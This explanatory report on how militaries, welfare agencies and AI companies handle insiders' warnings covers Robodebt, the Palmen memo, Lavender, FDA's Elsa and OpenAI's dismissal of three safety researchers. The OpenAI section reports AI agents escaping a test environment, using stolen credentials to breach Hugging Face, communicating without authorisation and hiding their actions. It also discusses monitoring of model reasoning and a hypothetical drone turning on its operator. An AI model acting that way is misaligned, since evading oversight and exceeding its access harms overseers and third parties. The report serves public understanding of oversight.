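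The Air Force more or less stopped talking. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview with Hamilton, a spokesperson replied that the service had quickly clarified his statement and would look for opportunities to share information about AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, called the response "a lost opportunity". He had helped create Project Maven, the Pentagon drone-footage programme that thousands of Google employees protested against in 2018. Shanahan wanted the Air Force to put Hamilton in front of 20 reporters to explain how it tests such systems. He also thought the scenario could not have happened as described and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught it, which makes his complaint about the silence more persuasive.

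Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, answered DefenseScoop on the substance. He called the thought experiment an example of the department "taking safety seriously" and said that it should increase confidence in military AI. He thus presented a warning as a reassurance, and he credited the department with an idea that, according to the society's note, came from outside the military. A charitable interpretation is that an officer who repeats an outsider's hypothetical to a hall full of weapons designers is thinking ahead about safety. But Horowitz did not say what the Pentagon does to stop a drone from treating its operator as an obstacle.

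Both versions of the story served the public badly. Sandboxx found that people mostly ignored the correction while the original story kept circulating, so a large audience still believed in a test that never took place. Readers who did see the correction learned above all that the story was wrong. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, Tuquero (2023) correctly rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and mentioned that Hamilton still thought the scenario possible. That possibility was the part worth debating, but it got little attention.

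### Hamilton's later career

Hamilton kept his posts and went on speaking about AI. Two months after the episode, the Air Force quoted him by name and title in Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), which announced that machine-learning software had flown a drone for three hours. He praised the flight's "multi-layer safety framework". In January 2024, the service's magazine released a 70-minute interview with him on military AI (Eddins, 2024, in *At Altitude*). In the introduction, Eddins blamed films and social media for the public's idea of AI as a violent rebel or tyrant, and did not mention the drone story.

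He also completed his command of the 96th Operations Group. He took over on 26 July 2022 (King, 2022, *96th Operations Group change of command*) and handed over exactly two years later (Veasley, 2024, *96th Operations Group Change of Command*). He has since retired from the Air Force as a colonel and become chief executive of STEM-ed. He discusses ethics and autonomy in flight in *AI and Autonomous Systems*, an episode of the Ecosystemic Futures podcast.

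None of this looks like discipline, but a quieter penalty, such as a lost promotion, cannot be ruled out because selection records are closed. Hamilton's final rank is poor evidence of such a penalty, since most colonels never become generals. The visible consequence was ridicule, mainly from outside the service. Shanahan thought it unfair for people to mock "this crazy colonel" when Hamilton was one of the few insiders whose job was to worry about such failures. The ridicule may be enough to make other officers speak less freely, though nobody has measured whether it did.

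Hamilton's general warning became official language. In London he had said that you cannot have a conversation about AI without talking about ethics. In 2024 Major General Evan Dertien, whose test centre includes Eglin, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that "you really can't talk about AI" without considering its ethical and responsible use. Hamilton had said much the same in 2022 without controversy. Of his remarks on the subject, only the one that seemed to report a particular failure in a particular test drew a denial. This fits the theoretical prediction that armed forces will retract and reframe more readily than they punish. It also suggests that the services tolerate talk about the dangers of AI as long as nobody links it to one of their own systems.

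The practical question has meanwhile become more pressing. Hamilton had worked on a programme to fly F-16 fighters autonomously, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports on the programme's test flights at Eglin in June 2026.

### Israeli officers on Lavender

When insiders speak anonymously, a military has nobody who can correct the record for it. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held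 across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It told the Guardian, which had early access to Abraham's findings, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

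This reply confirmed that Lavender existed but disputed its purpose. It only partly answered the officers' most serious allegation, which was about what analysts did under pressure. Analysts could follow a rule requiring them to verify each target and still spend only 20 seconds on each one. Targeting logs could show how long the checks took, but the military holds them. Because the officers are anonymous, outsiders also cannot ask them how many targets they each handled or whether their units were typical.

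A week later, the Guardian's *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024) reported on a talk that seemed to contradict the denial. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had spoken under his own first name about using machine learning to find new Hamas members during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The military denied any contradiction. Like Hamilton, the colonel was a senior officer speaking at a conference, but he presented the tool as a success. When his juniors called the same capability dangerous, the military treated their account as a misunderstanding.

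### The US Army's "very high risk" memo

In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Reuters described the leaked memo in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo says* (2025). Chiulli rated the prototype "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote, adding that the Army could not see what users were doing. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

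The faults concerned access and software security more than AI, but the case is useful because the concern was specific, written and official. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce such weaknesses. The Army did not say the memo was wrong or out of context. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

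Like Horowitz, Garciga presented a warning as proof that the system works. His case was stronger because Chiulli had examined a real product and listed faults that engineers could fix, whereas Horowitz could point only to a story. Under the theory in the previous section, armed forces should seldom confirm specific defects in weapons they are still using, and this confirmation is a partial exception. It was easier to make than most because the system was an early prototype, the leak had made denial pointless, and the Army could say that repairs were under way. Only a second assessment could show whether the repairs worked, and the public would probably not see it unless it also leaked.

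Chiulli sent the memo through an internal channel as a normal part of the job, and someone else made it public. An institution in this position can praise the memo's writer and still search for the leaker. Staff who see it do both will learn that it is safe to write candidly as long as the document stays internal.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government is only partly comparable, because the critic, Anthropic, was a supplier. The company sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

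Two courts reached different conclusions about designations of Anthropic that rested on different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

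Anthropic was negotiating a sale it could decline, and it had lawyers, other customers and a public platform. A serving officer has none of these advantages. In both cases, though, the best way to tell a sound reason from a pretext is to look at how the institution treats others who pose the same risk but did not object. Any company that trains and updates an AI model can influence how it behaves, including companies that never asked the Pentagon for limits. If the Pentagon accepts that risk from those companies, the security argument explains much less of what happened to Anthropic.

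## Case reports from civilian government agencies

The US and Israeli militaries withheld the records that might have settled their disputes with insiders. Civilian agencies guard their files too, but official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands later obtained the emails, drafts and legal advice behind two disastrous welfare programmes. These documents show what officials did with warnings long before their agencies had to comment publicly. A third case, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), involves a modern AI system, but the evidence comes only from press reports.

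| Case | Technology | How insiders raised the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Automated arithmetic, no machine learning | Internally, in emails and legal advice |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, memo of 2017 | Largely automated processing, with human decisions to stop payments | Internally, in a memo to managers |
| Elsa, United States, 2025 | A large language model, which is a form of machine learning | Anonymously, to reporters |

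The Dutch benefits office also used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, but the case in the memo began with inspectors' reports about a childminding agency.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked them to prove that their report was right. It demanded money back from anyone who could not, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

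Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported earning nothing while she was on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 in each of those fortnights. Unless she can find old payslips, she gets a bill for money she was entitled to keep. The law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so using averages without other evidence was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

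Human Services had reason to expect errors. Its own 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, objected early, according to Macdonald (2023) in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, called the proposal "flawed" because averaging was not consistent with the legislation. Internal legal advice reached a similar conclusion in more cautious language, but there is no evidence that Social Services passed it to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a law society journal. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, advised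 strongly against the proposal, and a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, took up the concern.

Human Services kept the method but described it differently. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief for the minister, along with any mention that the law would have to change. Social Services itself also softened the wording. Murray Kimber, a branch manager there, drafted an email stating that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but a later version was milder. Officials did not refute the warning or punish anyone who gave it, but the paper that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 left it out. The paper did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed", and the committee approved it.

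In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that managers were telling staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. In February 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, because she thought others were misleading Campbell about the scheme. She described the scheme as "stealing" from the people the department served, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Taylor retired that July after her warnings had achieved nothing, The Canberra Times reported, and first told her story publicly in December 2022.

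By then the scheme had been notorious for years. Public criticism grew quickly in late 2016. Reporters had examples of wrong debts and outsiders' doubts about the law, but the legal advice of 2014 stayed in government files. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Instead, according to the Attorney-General's Department, the government maintained that the system had not changed and went "on the attack in the media" against people who complained. Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.

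The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog that investigates complaints about government, had a chance to stop the scheme when it began an investigation in early 2017. According to the royal commission, Wilson, who had objected to averaging two years earlier, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. Social Services later handed over that advice, along with a newer one that the commission found a lawyer had written under pressure. The department also told the Ombudsman, falsely, that Human Services had revised its plan since the 2014 advice. The instructions behind that advice would have exposed the falsehood, but officials withheld them. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had intentionally misled the investigation.

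Income averaging under Australia's Robodebt scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019, nearly five years after the first written objections. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

The royal commission traced the failure largely to a drive for savings. Officials knew how much ministers wanted the savings and felt they had to "just get it done", so concerns about a half-developed proposal "went either unexpressed or unheard". The commission was struck by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The incentive resembles the one in the earlier model of an institution's choice. Ministers could announce savings at once, while welfare recipients bore most of the damage later.

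Penalties came late and were mostly light. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), 12 of the 16 officials under investigation had breached the public service code, 97 times in all. Four received sanctions, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The law did not allow sanctions against officials who had already left, though some might otherwise have faced dismissal. The New Daily (2024) reported that Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to public criticism and whistleblower complaints.

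The inquiries agreed about the scheme but reached different conclusions about some of the people who ran it. The royal commission found that Campbell knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to apply a legal definition of corruption, found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but not by Campbell, former minister Scott Morrison or two others. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal court.

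Many staff were still afraid to give their names in 2023, after the scheme had ended and a different party had taken power. Johnson (2023) reported that employees sent the royal commission anonymous submissions because they feared repercussions. Donnelly, the national secretary of a public service union, alleges that managers "weaponised" the code of conduct to silence frontline workers. The union has an interest in making this claim, and managers seem to have ignored the best-documented objectors more often than they disciplined them. However, several officials under investigation told the Australian Public Service Commission that their workplaces were hostile to critical analysis. These officials had a reason to blame the culture, but they were often describing it from senior positions.

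### The Palmen memo

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly stopped many parents' payments and demanded that they repay past benefits. Sandra Palmen joined the office in September 2016 as its coordinator for technical and legal standards. A manager asked her to look at the CAF-11 Hawaii case, in which the office had stopped paying parents who used one childminding agency, after inspection reports raised suspicions of fraud. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces what happened to her advice.

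On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such disputes, ruled in favour of one of the parents. Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She asked how the office could have stopped benefits for 300 people on the wrong legal basis and left objections unanswered for two years. She called its conduct "laakbaar", or blameworthy. She advised managers to uphold the parents' complaints, offer compensation and overhaul their procedures. She also predicted heavy criticism from the national ombudsman, who was already investigating.

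One manager who read the memo was shocked, called it a very big issue and wanted the director to see it as soon as possible, but asked for one change. Palmen had written that she had no part in the decision to appeal the parent's earlier court victory and would have advised against it. The new version said only that the office "could/should" have made a different choice, which kept the criticism but removed the admission that managers had not consulted their own expert.

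The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March. It set up one group to improve procedures and another to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The negotiators rejected Palmen's proposed settlement because the parents would have given up their right to appeal, which was a reasonable worry. But they also insisted that the parents first provide proof of their claims, while the lawyer wanted a single settlement for all her clients. By June the talks had stalled, and the parents had received no compensation. The director had not told the head of the tax authority about the memo, preferring to wait for the ombudsman's findings.

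Palmen left in May 2017. PwC found that one of her reasons was a disagreement about where her job belonged in the organisation. Although the timing of her departure suggests retaliation, managers had decided that question around the New Year, more than two months before she wrote the March memo, so their decision cannot have been a response to it. The decision put her further from the management team, which may have reduced her influence. Other reasons may also have contributed to her departure.

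The memo then dropped out of sight, at first because of poor record-keeping. Nobody sent it to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the archive, and Palmen had not dated or signed it. In June 2019 Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for benefits, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Palmen supplied the memo the same day. The next day an official asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was meant to keep a reconstruction of the memo's history clean. A draft briefing sheet for Snel referred to the memo, but officials left that sheet out of the final set, and PwC found no clear explanation.

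Government auditors learned of the memo two days before they published a report in March 2020 and decided it fell outside their scope. That summer parliament set up its own inquiry, and Palmen sent the memo in again. A civil servant held it back because the inquiry had asked only for documents that had reached the tax authority's deputy head or above. Members of parliament eventually found the reference to the memo in the old briefing sheet and asked for it. The ministry released a redacted version in October 2020 and the full text in December.

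The civil servant was applying the inquiry's own criterion, which was probably meant to establish what senior people knew. But a search limited to warnings that reached them will miss the ones that middle managers stopped, and will make senior people look uninformed whether or not they had tried to find out.

The government later told parliament that Palmen's analysis was accurate and that it regretted not following her advice. She went on to become the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents. In September 2025 the benefits service wrote an internal memo warning that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents. Her ministry said the memo never reached her (de Kruif, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*). She had good reason to want such warnings, but she still depended on someone below her to pass them on.

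### FDA staff on Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an AI assistant called Elsa on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule. Its uses included speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans. Two days later, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. Later that month, agency officials told a conference that they had taken critical steps to stop Elsa from hallucinating (Regulatory Focus, 2025).

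In July CNN published interviews with six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it invented studies. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Another complained of losing time because Elsa required constant vigilance, Futurism reported.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary told CNN, "I have not heard those specific concerns," and stressed that staff could choose whether to use Elsa, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. He may not have heard them, but complaints about wrong answers had been in print since early June. Letting staff opt out does little to protect patients if a colleague relies on an invented study. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* pointed out that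 Makary had previously said Elsa would revolutionise drug approvals, but now told CNN that most staff were using it for its "organization abilities".

The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, was more candid. He acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. His response partly endorsed the complaint and was hard to reconcile with the assurances officials had given a month earlier. It also turned a complaint about one agency's tool into a remark about the technology in general.

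The FDA could easily test the staff's claim by checking how many of a few hundred studies cited by Elsa exist. The press reports give no such figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether invented studies are rare or common. They also cannot tell how the agency treated the staff who spoke, because anonymity would help protect them from punishment but would also hide any that occurred.

### Ministers, lawyers and inquiries

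Agency officials work for politicians, who can lose office over a failed programme. In Australia this gave officials a reason to hide the legal problem, but it also gave the next government a reason to expose the problem. The royal commission followed the change of government in 2022, and the new prime minister said earlier ministers had dismissed concerns from public servants, among others. This fits the prediction that critics of a programme are more likely to win endorsement once its political opponents take over. The Dutch case shows that a change of leader is not necessary, because Mark Rutte was prime minister both when Palmen wrote her memo and when parliament opened its inquiry.

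The two welfare cases offer less support for the prediction that agencies will discipline critics of a current programme. Managers mostly overruled the objectors, edited their words or did not reply. One likely reason is that the objectors raised their concerns only internally, where an agency can neutralise a warning without punishing anyone.

Many of the warnings came from lawyers or from officials citing the law. Lawyers can object without seeming disloyal, because advising on the law is their job and they judge a programme against rules that a court can enforce. An agency that dislikes the advice can keep it confidential, leave it in draft or look for a second opinion. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that lawyers at Social Services were still seeking advice to justify averaging in September 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt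 Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies attach legal advice to the proposals they send to Cabinet. It also recommended that Social Services finalise draft advice or record a decision not to, and suggested a three-month limit. Such rules would help less with the many AI hazards that break no law.

Official inquiries can compel witnesses and compare a department's public statements with its emails, which journalists cannot do. But inquiries are slow. The royal commission reported more than eight years after Mason called averaging flawed, too late to prevent most of the damage. Like other public cases, inquiries also give a skewed picture of critics, because governments open them after disasters, when the people who objected have usually turned out to be right.

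The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no further recommendations in 2026 because the government had already changed how agencies prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. Those reforms make it harder to hide legal advice from ministers and watchdogs. For frontline workers like Taylor, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended an open way to give feedback and a process for managers to review and answer it. These measures depend more on how managers behave. ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* warns that the culture will not change unless leaders help their staff make sense of what went wrong.

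## Case reports from AI companies: staff who were dismissed

AI companies have dismissed several people who had raised concerns, whereas managers at the Australian and Dutch welfare agencies mostly ignored their objectors. Each time, the company said the concern was not the reason for the dismissal. The most detailed recent case involves three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported their dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They made their case publicly only after losing their jobs, so the dispute is about how OpenAI treats staff who raise concerns internally and discuss them with outside experts.

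### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This was the most serious of several break-ins that summer. The agents also communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

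Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Despite the headline, the executives did reply, saying that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. It is unclear whether either employee was among the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, so the emails are better evidence of how executives handled a warning than of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

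OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that the two were right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October the company said its new monitors, in a replay of the breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the people who build the monitors already know what the agents did. But if the result is even roughly correct, better monitoring could have given staff a day or more to step in.

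After the breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. Their report, which METR released in late August, described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, but called the two organisations' investigation "brief". Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

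### How the dismissals happened

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. This works less well on newer models, a problem that much of the researchers' work concerned. Korbak had investigated why overseers could learn less from the reasoning of Astra-class models, OpenAI's newest, and Balesni was working on a joint commitment by several companies to keep such reasoning readable. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about concerns over a secret technique behind Astra. Someone had leaked information, and the three researchers later came under suspicion.

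On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an external auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

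OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

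The disappearing messages prove little, because many people who work on security use that setting out of habit and it deletes all messages, innocent or not. An employer can reasonably object to staff using it for work, since it destroys the only record of what they told an outsider, including evidence that might have cleared them. The phone checks are a separate worry for other staff, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them, because a personal phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter.

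In its first public statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. The next day OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

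### The two accounts

OpenAI has not published a specific charge against any of the three. Forlini reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations without giving details. Most of what outsiders know about the individual accusations comes from the press and from the researchers, who have described what managers told them and responded to some rumours.

| Allegation, and where it comes from | The researchers' reply | What outsiders have not been able to check |
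|---|---|---|
| Someone leaked to The Information (rumour) | None of the three was the source, and the article damaged their own work | Who the source was |
| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way (his account of what managers told him) | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow policies that were still developing | Which messages the company objected to, and whether METR received anything it should not have |
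| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak (his account) | He never shared company intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed | What he shared, and what his managers approved |
| Wang opened an executive's email (her account) | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to IT and the mailbox logs |
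| The three had disappearing Signal chats with Greenblatt (press reports) | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | What the deleted messages contained |
| Someone shared a board-level memo (rumour inside OpenAI) | Nobody raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake | Whether anyone shared it, and who |
| All three broke policy more than once (OpenAI's statement to NPR) | They worked within the company's norms at the time | Which rules, on which dates |

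The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules. The researchers mostly say they acted in good faith while norms were changing. Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak "did his best" to handle it with care. He could have done so and still broken a rule. Balesni and Wang make firmer claims, which documents could disprove.

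Korbak and OpenAI give different accounts of METR's role in the dismissals. Korbak says managers told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was losing his job over his communications with METR. OpenAI told Forlini about a pattern of violations and did not link the firings to METR, and it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Both accounts could be true if the communications with METR were one of several alleged violations. METR could say what it received, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

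OpenAI had good reasons to tighten security that autumn. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff had complained to the company's leaders and board for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its secrets with relative ease. In August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. US agents arrested an engineer in October on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but the arrest probably did not prompt the dismissals. Free Press Journal places the dismissals after the arrest, but the Journal had reported them on 1 October, and the Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October.

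A security drive would explain the dismissals even if the company was not hostile to safety research. It would also fit the researchers' complaint that conduct "considered normal last month" had become a reason to fire people. Dismissing staff for what they did under the old rules is much harder to defend than changing the rules.

The leak to The Information is especially hard to attribute to anyone. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work separate, with strict access controls. If 30 people knew about the design, suspecting three of them requires more evidence than their interest in the subject and their contacts outside the company.

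### Agreement with people it had dismissed

On 7 October, the day before the researchers went public, an unnamed research leader told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, according to NPR. OpenAI endorsed the recommendations and disciplined the researchers, which is consistent, since a person can be right about safety policy and still leak a document.

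The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to avoid developments that make models still harder to monitor. They also asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If OpenAI strongly agreed that staff needed clearer rules on this, its claim that the researchers had broken "clear policies" looks weaker, at least for Korbak and Balesni. The company could answer that other rules were clear, such as those on executives' email or record-keeping, but it hasn't said which rules it meant.

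Agreeing with safety concerns also committed OpenAI to little. Its chief scientist had said that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it said was harder to monitor than earlier models. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR off or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors show that it did not end such access altogether.

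### Colleagues, commentators and Congress

The researchers said the dismissals, and the rumours about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang told staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Colleagues who understood the dismissals this way have reason to be more careful, even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, because they cannot tell which behaviour to avoid.

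Nobody has published a measurement of this chilling effect. The three have an interest in the claim and no longer work at the company. The memo suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought staff needed some reassurance, since companies rarely announce that they do not fire people for raising concerns unless someone is worried about it. Five people who knew the company still described its security lapses to Reuters for the article that AsiaOne carried in November, but they did so anonymously, as theory predicts after a visible punishment.

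OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Officials at the Pentagon and the US Army similarly presented warnings as proof that the system works. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned in April, was more critical, writing of AI leaders in general that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

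In a 2026 Fortune article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch used the dismissals as evidence against voluntary oversight. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They also criticized the company's wider record of disclosure. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

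The authors, some of whom support AI whistleblowers, overstate the contradiction they describe. A bank can open its books to an auditor and still forbid a clerk to text account details to the auditor's friend. Their point about trust is better. OpenAI has been slow to disclose its own failures, so it is poorly placed to ask the public to accept its description of the misconduct without evidence.

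Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. Several covered issues central to the case, namely what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

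It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline, and a letter from members of Congress cannot compel a reply. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who led the October letter, had also written to OpenAI in August about the summer's incidents. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because it did not include the logs he had asked for. The lawmakers later complained that the answer had also left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Their October letter assumed that the three were "apparent whistleblowers" and that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with a safety group, but both points are in dispute.

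### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Two earlier cases are comparable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with members of the board. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter that called on the board to resign for removing Altman. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents.

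In Aschenbrenner's account, unlike the others, the company named the concern itself as the reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had explicitly said it was dismissing him, rather than warning him, because of the security memo. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side and noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. The company later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund. The later complaints in AsiaOne suggest that his worry about security was reasonable and that other staff shared it, but they do not show why he was dismissed.

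Aschenbrenner's case also counts a little against the researchers of 2026. Balesni's defence is nearly the same as his, that he shared material with outside experts after removing the sensitive parts. After 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had public notice that the company might dismiss someone for that. However, Balesni says that board members and senior executives supported the work, which Aschenbrenner did not claim and which emails could confirm.

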